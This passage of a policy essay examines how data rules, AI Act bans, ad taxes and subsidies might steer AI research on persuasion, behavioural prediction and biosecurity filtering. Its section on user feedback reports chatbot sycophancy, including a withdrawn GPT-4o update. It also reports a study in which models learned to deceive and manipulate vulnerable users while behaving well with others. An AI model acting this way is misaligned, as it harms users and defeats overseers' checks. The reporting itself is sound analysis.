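A chatbot without a profile of someone still soon learns about them from the conversation. If someone says they oppose a tram line because their street will be closed for a year, the chatbot can answer that objection directly. The experiments therefore measure what a profile adds to the information people volunteer in conversation, and a rule against profiling would not remove that information.

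### Shopping with a chatbot

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most persuasion experiments measure what people say they believe rather than what they do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices by having 2,012 frequent e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or one of five leading language models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored".

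When a search page showed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that also listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced the share only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The chatbots often tailored their pitch, linking a sponsored book to the reader's tastes far more often than other books. But readers were even more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed doubts about the other books, or described them flatly, than when it tailored its pitch. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

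The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so nobody had to predict which readers would want them. An ad network uses click records to find the few people who might buy a particular thriller, whereas a persuasive chatbot can recommend it to whoever turns up, using only what that person says. However, the stakes were tiny. In each group, only 30% to 39% of participants preferred keeping their book to receiving a dollar. Changing which book someone picks is much easier than getting them to spend money they had not planned to spend.

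### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The most realistic test so far suggests that the main obstacle to persuasion by a chatbot is getting people to discuss the subject at all. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks so that they would be familiar with it. Participants who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the assistant argued against some participants' view of it.

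This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

After five weeks, only a third of the people with the hidden persuader had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who saw a mention was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

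Velez and colleagues did not vary how much the assistant knew about its users, so their experiment does not measure the value of personal data. It does show that weeks of familiarity are not enough to make a hidden persuader powerful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) separated familiarity from personalisation by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had their personal details.

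Personal data might still help companies reach people when they are open to persuasion. A company with detailed behavioural records could predict who is undecided, or who is about to look for a new phone contract, and start the conversation then. None of these experiments tested that use of data, which may well be more valuable than tailoring the argument.

### Predicting choices from experiments and payments

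Choosing whom to approach means predicting behaviour, and for this language models need more than general text. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025) took an open language model from Meta and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In one typical task, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The text lists each choice and what it paid, and the model learns to predict the next choice. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people whose choices were not in its training data better than the original model did.

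Critics dispute the claim by Centaur's developers that it is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. The same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers through different processes, so matching human choices does not show that Centaur thinks like a human.

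These are good objections to Centaur as an account of human psychology, but they matter little to a company that wants forecasts, such as an advertiser that doesn't need to know why people click. The more important limit for advertising is that Centaur predicts how someone will act in a task described to it, not whether a particular person needs running shoes this week.

Payment companies have the records for that kind of forecast. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) describes a Visa model that learns from customers' past payments. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business payments, the model learned from six billion card transactions by predicting each cardholder's next one, including the merchant and the amount. *TransactionGPT* (2025) applies the same idea to billions of transactions and compares predicting a person's next purchase to predicting the next word in a sentence.

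*CADENCE* also describes PRAGMA, a 2026 model trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people. One of its tasks was to predict whether a subscription payment would repeat the following month. Neither making the model a hundred times larger nor adding a component already trained on general text improved these forecasts much. This is only one task, but the result suggests that computing power and general text are not good substitutes for informative payment records. Restricting access to such records could therefore limit this kind of prediction far more than persuasion.

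Restricting access to payment histories would hold back useful work too. Yeh and Saini report that TREASURE improved the detection of abnormal payments by 111% over existing systems and improved recommendation models by 104%. The same payment histories are used both to detect abnormal payments, which can stop a thief from using a stolen card, and to make recommendations, which can help a shop sell more.

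### Learning from users' reactions

Developers also train chatbots on how people react to them. Suppose users ask a chatbot about their business plans, and 70% click the thumbs-up button when it calls the plan brilliant, but only 40% do when it points out that costs exceed revenue. Training on these ratings makes the first kind of reply more likely, even though nobody told the model to flatter anyone. If the developer rewards time spent in the app instead, the model learns to give replies that keep people talking.

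This tendency to please is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The problem is hard to catch with ratings because users may like the behavior, as those who tried the update before its release had seemed to.

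Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme version with simulated users. Their models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a hundred random conversations would expect only two to involve vulnerable users. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens with real users.

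Feedback can also teach persuasion directly. The second model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study learned from 56,283 conversations in which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion moved. At each turn, it picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

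These feedback data are personal, and political opinions are particularly sensitive, but a developer can get them by paying volunteers. At 2 euros each, 56,283 conversations would cost about 113,000 euros, which is very little for a large AI company. Requiring consent would therefore hardly slow this research, though it would matter more for models that learn continuously from millions of ordinary users.

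### Which rules reach which data

Existing privacy rules are strictest about detailed records of individuals, which matter most for prediction and much less for persuasion. But a company with a chatbot can also get such records directly from its users, as Meta does when it uses their conversations to choose ads. Rahman and colleagues report that ChatGPT users have been able to connect their bank accounts for personal financial advice since June 2026.

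Restricting behavioural records could even encourage research on persuasion. If forecasts of who wants running shoes become worse or more expensive, a shop has more reason to want a chatbot that can sell shoes to whoever starts a conversation. This follows from the theory of directed technical change if forecasting and persuasion are good substitutes, but nobody has yet tested whether companies have responded this way. A ban on manipulative uses would apply regardless of what data a developer had used.

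| Type of data | What it adds to persuasion | What it adds to prediction | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Most of the ability, including the facts chatbots use in arguments | General knowledge of how people behave, but little about a particular person | The GDPR, where the text contains personal information; Apple's prompt does not apply to public web text |
| Personal profiles | About 0.4 points out of 9 in politics; possibly much more for personal decisions such as investments | A description of the person whose behaviour a company wants to forecast | The GDPR; Apple's prompt, if a company tracks people across other companies' apps and sites |
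| Feedback | 0.6 to 2.3 points when developers train on measured changes of opinion; ratings can also teach flattery and manipulation | The outcomes a model needs to correct its forecasts | The GDPR, where feedback relates to an identifiable person; Apple's prompt covers sales in other companies' apps but not ratings in a chatbot's own app |
| Behaviour logs | Possibly whom to approach and when, which these experiments did not test | Most of what a model needs to forecast an individual's clicks and purchases | The GDPR; Apple's prompt for tracking across companies, but not for a company's own records |

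## Leaving dangerous subjects out of training data

Some AI developers restrict data to prevent a particular capability, whereas European lawmakers, Apple and X restricted it for other reasons. These developers remove text about biological weapons, for example, before they train a language model, and then test how much the model knows about the subject. This is the most direct test of whether removing data removes a capability, because the developers choose what to remove and can train a second model on the full text for comparison.

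### How filtering works

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team first defined the unwanted subject using an existing test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone might need to understand before trying to make a weapon. The answers are not dangerous in themselves, so the team could publish its results.

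To score the documents, the team used a language model to list about 6,000 characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. A program then searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms, about one in twelve. This could flag a history of cholera or a vet's advice page, so the team also trained a small classifier to check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

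The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One trained on the full text, and another on the text without any of the flagged documents. For a third, the team used the classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final stage of training, which uses more specialised text. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

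Finally, the team tested what the models knew. Multiple-choice scores can mislead, because a model could get 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

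| | Full text | Keyword filter only | Classifier check in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | none | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | none | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Unwanted subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Unwanted subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

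When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice they stayed well above that level, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or learned to spot likely answers. General ability hardly changed. The rise to 57.9% comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and may be due to chance.

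EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That may be right for these four general tests, but they could easily miss a loss in a field like veterinary medicine.

### Anthropic's experiment and newer methods

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, and the team removed those that scored above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology.

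At the filtering threshold Anthropic's team chose, the score on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the part of the score that reflects knowledge fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. O'Brien and colleagues' second filter halved the equivalent part of their model's multiple-choice score, though on different questions. Anthropic's team found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. They give the model's size only as "medium" and do not report how much text they removed.

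Even a narrow subject can be hard to define. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful was the most accurate. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices on real text, the model trained on the filtered data had a slightly higher score on weapons questions, not a lower one. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

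A filter can also remove only part of a document. If a travel article has one paragraph about malaria pills, the developer can hide that paragraph and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. Their largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

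Filtering keeps the removed knowledge from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative, developed with the company AE Studio, that stores what a model learns about a subject such as virology in a separate part that the developer can delete or keep. A vetted laboratory could then use the complete model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the part worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

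That warning matters because all these models are far weaker than the best commercial ones. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it still knows. Excluded knowledge can also sometimes be restored later, though *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made this much harder for medical knowledge by both filtering out the subject and actively suppressing it during training.

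Companies already filter training data to some extent. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it removed harmful content from the training data of its open-weight model (one that anyone can download), "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Other developers do less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions. EleutherAI thinks companies publish few details about their filters because they want to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits, so outsiders can't tell how well the filters work.

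### Viral genomes and Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that learns from DNA instead of text. It learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data.

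Evo 2 predicts those genomes poorly. It estimates how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins about as well as the best comparable models, but its estimates for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. This test is less direct than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained matching models with and without the filtered text, but such a large gap in an otherwise strong model is hard to explain without the missing data.

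Filtering genomes is also easier than filtering text. Genome databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude a group of viruses by name, without needing a classifier to judge what a document means.

### Proposals for tiered access

A developer can leave out viral genomes, but another developer can still download them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose to control access to the data. The team includes researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and the research institute RAND. They argue that computing power and software are easy to get, while new data on pathogens take money and expertise to produce. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

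| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who downloads what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
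| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Advance screening, as well as the secure system |

In the secure system, researchers would send their programs to the data and receive only checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as publicly funded scientists and apply only to new data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall data already on the open web.

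Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the group endorsed the general idea of data controls, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) suggests managed access to American biological data, partly to make scattered datasets easier to combine. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to the AI tools instead of the data. NTI's Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

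### Objections from researchers

The most serious objection is that controls could slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post otherwise friendly to the proposal, looks back at early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates, all before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

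Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to judge the new coronavirus outbreak significant before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An exception that starts automatically, for instance when a virus new to humans appears, would avoid waiting for a panel but would also open the data just when they might be most dangerous.

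Researchers have also had bad experiences with gatekeepers. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have called some decisions arbitrary. They propose fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticises GISAID, a private organisation that runs a major database of viral sequences, for cutting off leading projects without justification.

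Vague rules are another problem. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American policies for relying on scientists' judgement of what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They want the board to replace it with lists of virus families and types of data. They acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If those predictions are accurate enough, the relatively open level 1 data could be more dangerous than its classification implies.

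No government appears to have adopted the tiers. The United States introduced a policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens in 2026, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find its wording too vague. Both that policy and the draft on laboratory safety in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) concern experiments. Other plans would make more data available to AI developers. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a set of recommendations to Congress, calls for a single entry point to high-quality biological data and standards for making the data ready for AI. Expanding access in this way is compatible with restricting dangerous data if the restricted tiers stay small.

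### Why persuasion is harder to filter out

Text about biological weapons is easier to filter out than text that tries to influence people, because it is a small part of the internet and uses unusual words. No list of 6,000 terms would pick out attempts to influence people, which include adverts, sermons, court judgments, restaurant reviews and a doctor's leaflet on giving up smoking.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of the documents it targets. If a narrow subject takes up 0.1% of 400 million documents, the filter leaves 20,000 documents on that subject. If 30% of the documents are written to persuade, it leaves 6 million of those, probably more than enough for a model to learn from, and removes over a quarter of the training text. Even a perfect filter might not help much, since chatbots persuade people largely by giving them facts, which also appear in text written for other purposes.

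O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. In other teams' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for domains of knowledge than for particular behaviours. Persuasion depends on both, so it is likely to be hard to remove by filtering.

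No one seems to have published an attempt to filter persuasion or manipulation out of training data. Rathi and Radford mention disinformation campaigns as something developers want to prevent, but they tested filtering only on medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people, which is a much narrower target. The closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removed discussions of AI to try to make a model better behaved. Adding made-up examples of well-behaved AI helped, but the further gains from filtering were too small to justify the effort.

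A filter that did recognise persuasion could also be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could help censors, notes that keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, while filters based on language models can remove whole viewpoints. A government that required developers to remove "manipulative" political text would have to decide whose political views counted as manipulative.

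Companies are also more likely to work around a data restriction when it loses them a lot of money. Meta looked for substitutes for its lost purchase records because the records had earned it so much. A chatbot company that removes text about weapons loses few customers, so it has little reason to work around its own filter. Persuasive ability is worth a great deal to anyone who sells advertising, so companies would pay to get it back even if a good filter removed it.

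### One model and the whole field

Filtering training data changes what one model learns, but other teams can still build the missing capability. Evo 2's developers left out certain viruses, while *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained specifically on viral genomes. It reports that the model's developers considered the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans. Both decisions may be reasonable, but each team set its own limits. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might learn from data held by companies or states.

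Tiered access could affect the whole field because every developer would face the same limits on new data. Existing data would remain public, however, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that tiered access can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

Restricting access to data might also change what researchers choose to study. A biologist who expects to wait months for data on human viruses might model bacteria or crops instead. Academic scientists have less money at stake than ad companies, so they may be easier to redirect. But the same delay would discourage researchers who want the data to design vaccines, and the fall in clinical trials after the GDPR suggests that this risk is real.

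## Taxes, bans on uses and subsidies as alternatives

Instead of restricting data, a government that wants less research on influencing people can forbid particular uses of AI, tax the revenue from them or pay for other research. Suppose an ad platform is considering a project that would cost $100 million and raise its ad revenue by $150 million. A data restriction makes the project less effective or more expensive, but the company may find a method that needs less data. That method would not help if the law forbade the product or a tax took half the added revenue, leaving $75 million.

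One advantage of data rules is that lawmakers don't have to define the harmful product. Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* (2022) argues that making companies disclose where their data came from, and letting people have their own data removed from trained models, could help rein in harmful uses without the need to define "narrow, ephemeral brackets of high-risk algorithms". The EU's bans on uses show how hard such brackets are to define.

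### Bans on manipulative AI and on profiling

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative or exploitative AI since February 2025. The first ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the system leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty in a harmful way. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

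Much commercial persuasion probably remains legal. A chatbot that talks people into buying a sponsored e-book may manipulate them, but it doesn't do them significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not harmful manipulation in itself. And a regulator has to show what people would otherwise have decided, which researchers can usually establish only with a control group.

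The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the ban affects research only through the sales a company expects to lose. Those losses may be small if the company can legally use a persuasive model to sell shoes and books. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the first draft of the ban, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. They saw a small chance that the ban on subliminal techniques would change the design of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and videos people see.

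The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, to choose ads. It also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Platforms may not show profile-based ads to users they know to be minors, so a forecast of which ad a 15-year-old will click on loses most of its commercial value in Europe, however little data it needs. Platforms can still use the same model to make forecasts about adults.

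It is hard to tell how well these limits work. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has not yet made clear whether large platforms' measures protect users from harm caused by their ad systems. It also finds that much innovation in online advertising has moved away from the EU's goals on privacy, safety and fair competition, and that AI could make this worse. This is a bad sign for how well Europe's rules together steer research, though innovation might have moved even further from those goals without them.

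### Political ads disappear from Meta and Google

Since 10 October 2025, an EU regulation has allowed platforms to target political ads using personal data only if they collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Each ad must also carry a label that shows who paid for it.

Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU four days before the rules applied. It blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google left the market too. In the German commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, Dachwitz (2026) sees the withdrawal as a calculated choice not to comply.

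The companies gave up little money. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), German parties and other political actors spent about 14 million euros on ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. Even in 2021, Meta earned about that much from ads worldwide in just over an hour.

Contrary to what lawmakers wanted, the withdrawal hurt mainstream parties more than the far-right AfD. The AfD had accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms, while the Greens had spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me thinks this imbalance probably helped shape the result of the Saxony-Anhalt state election in September 2026. That is speculative, since ad spending is weak evidence of how many votes the ads would have won.

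Meta's own ban has also failed to keep out all political ads. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing in September 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes how social media platforms systemically failed to enforce their rules during Hungary's April 2026 election.

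Even so, the regulation ended most paid political advertising on two huge platforms almost at once. Neither the GDPR nor Apple's prompt had that effect on any kind of advertising. But the models used to select political ads are also used to select ads for products such as shoes, so Meta had almost no reason to change its research. Meta also still uses its models to determine which unpaid political posts people see.

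### A tax on digital advertising

A tax could reach far more of the revenue. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a flat 50% tax on a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year, starting with revenue earned in the United States. They would tax revenue rather than profits because companies can shift profits to tax havens, and they would exempt subscriptions.

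They aim to change how platforms make money. A platform that sells ads needs to hold people's attention, and they argue that outrage, jealousy and sensational news do this well. A platform funded by subscriptions has more reason to care whether people value it. They also hope that companies would then put more effort into AI that makes workers more productive.

A 50% tax on advertising revenue would leave a platform with only $75 million from a project that earns $150 million from ads. If the project costs $100 million, the platform would drop it. A project that earned the same amount from subscriptions would still be worthwhile. A 50% tax on profits would not have this effect if the platform could deduct its research costs, because it would still keep half of the $50 million profit. If research on ad forecasting pays 1.5 times as much as the alternative, the revenue tax would lower that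 ratio to 0.75, enough to make researchers switch.

This assumes that the platform bears the tax. In 2020, Austria began collecting a 5% tax on online advertising and Britain a 2% tax on large digital companies. That November, Google added fees at the same rates to advertisers' bills. However, advertisers bid for most of Google's ad space in auctions. If a shop will pay at most 1 euro for a click, it may respond to a 5% fee by bidding 95 cents, in which case Google bears most of the tax.

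These taxes show that governments can collect money from advertising platforms, but they are too small to test whether a tax redirects research. A 5% tax would lower the ratio only from 1.5 to about 1.43. These taxes are also politically fragile. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax, the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with the United States.

The economist Paul Romer has proposed a graduated tax. Companies would pay nothing on their first $5 billion of digital ad revenue and increasingly high rates above that, up to about 60% for Google and Facebook on 2021 figures. A platform with $20 billion in ad revenue could escape this tax by splitting into four equal companies, whereas under the flat tax, splitting would only reduce the bill from $9.75 billion to $9 billion. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer the flat tax because they think smaller platforms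 with the same business model would do the same damage. They say Romer is more concerned with market power, although Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax* says he also wants to promote subscriptions.

Either tax would be a poorly targeted way to discourage behavioural prediction. It would tax an ad on a page about marathons at the same rate as one that Meta chose using a person's browsing history. Subscription services also predict behaviour, for example to stop customers from leaving. A company whose chatbot earned a commission on each sale, rather than a fee for each ad, might avoid the tax completely. And people who can't afford subscriptions could lose services that are now free.

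### Paying for other research

A government could subsidise other research rather than use taxes or bans to make behavioural prediction less profitable. If behavioural prediction pays 1.5 times as much as the alternative, the subsidy would have to raise the alternative's return by half to match it. In the clean/dirty model, the government could end the subsidy once the alternative had caught up, but that could take many years and a great deal of money. In November 2026, Stanford HAI announced grants totalling $3.5 million for seven teams working on AI in medicine, science, law and education. By comparison, Acemoglu and Johnson put Meta's expected ad revenue for 2024 at $138 billion.

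Governments can also provide data. Chinese police video helped firms develop more facial recognition products, and public data can help with other work in the same way. The best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have added to since 1971. One of the strongest research teams at Google's parent company spent years on proteins, even though the company earns most of its revenue from ads.

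The archive was surely not the only reason, since DeepMind also wanted to solve a famous scientific problem. But without the archive, the team would have had little to train on. Ad revenue helped pay for AlphaFold, which illustrates an objection to the advertising tax.

Public data are limited as a tool for steering research because anyone can use them for any purpose. The same health records could train a model that finds tumours or one that decides who sees ads for diet pills. A government that allowed only the tumour model would be restricting how the data are used, in addition to making them public.

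*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) offers a general principle for choosing what to fund, which is to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it, so that protection arrives first. It distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky product less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For behavioural prediction, these might be a recommender system that avoids exploiting compulsive users, a program that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them, and ads that match the page rather than the reader.

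The principle requires funders to predict what a technology will do, which is difficult for general methods. To build a program that detects manipulation, for example, researchers need a model of what manipulates people, and someone else could use that model to write better sales pitches. Subsidised research can also grow without drawing anyone away from advertising, because new people may enter the field instead. If they don't, some of the money will raise the salaries of the researchers already in it.

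### Acting before or after the harm is known

Governments often have to judge how harmful a technology is before many people have used it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this problem with two technologies, A and B, that suit different industries. A fixed number of scientists divide their time between them, and each success improves a technology by one step. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it.

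Suppose each step adds 10 units of benefit, and a harmful technology does 14 units of harm in total. If A is harmful, its first version leaves society 4 units worse off, but its second leaves society 6 units better off. B does not exist yet. If there is a 10% chance that B is harmful, its first version is worth 8.6 units on average, and most scientists should work on B. If the chance is 40%, B is worth only 4.4 units, and most should keep improving A even though everyone knows it is harmful, which Gans calls doubling down.

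He then compares four ways to regulate A. A ban on research does worst, because companies keep using the harmful version they already have. A ban on use prevents that, but it also blocks an improved version whose benefits would outweigh its harm. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, since companies will pay it only if the technology is good enough to justify the tax.

Liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it occurs, does at least as well as the tax, because the tax applies only to a technology already known to be harmful, while the threat of liability also makes companies careful with B. The ranking changes if the harm is very large. If A did 25 units of harm, even its second version would leave society worse off, which would strengthen the case for a ban.

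The model fits manipulation poorly in one respect. It assumes that a technology does the same harm however good it becomes, but a more persuasive chatbot can probably do more harm. Gans also considers the case where harm grows as the technology improves, and there the argument for doubling down no longer holds. If harm is always 1.4 times the benefit, the first version leaves society 4 units worse off and the second leaves it 8 units worse off.

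Liability also works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to a company. A woman who takes out a bad loan after talking to a chatbot may never realise that it manipulated her. Gans shows that liability is also less effective when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, a law review article, argues that it would not matter whether a policy applied before or after the harm if everyone were fully rational and well informed and could borrow or insure freely. In practice, a manager who expects to leave next year may worry more about a tax due now than about a lawsuit in ten years.

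### Research in other countries

Companies can avoid a national ban on research by moving their laboratories abroad. They cannot avoid a tax on ads shown in the United States or a ban on products sold in the EU this way, because both depend on where the customers are. But each government controls only part of the revenue. If the EU accounted for a quarter of a platform's ad revenue, a 50% tax there would cut the worldwide total by only 12.5%. The ratio of 1.5 would fall to about 1.31, and researchers would stay in advertising.

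But European rules can have effects beyond Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that a company may sell its EU-compliant product everywhere if the European market is too large to abandon and a separate version would be expensive. They expected this for some of the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices. They expected a smaller effect from the Digital Services Act, because of the costs of running different versions in different places.

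Online advertising has fitted that expectation so far. Meta switched off political ads only in the EU, and initially left Europe out when it began using chatbot conversations to choose ads. Rules on training data may spread more easily, because training a second large model costs far more than switching off a category of ads.

Other governments may also copy European law. California copied the GDPR's wording on automated decisions into its privacy law but, as Stanford HAI pointed out, didn't limit it to decisions with legal consequences. As written, the law could have covered a program that checks a customer's age on a car rental website.

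### When governments relax the rules

Gans notes that a government may be tempted to lift a ban once the technology has improved. Researchers who expect this have a reason to keep working on the technology, just as many ad companies had a reason to wait when they doubted that Google would remove cookies from Chrome.

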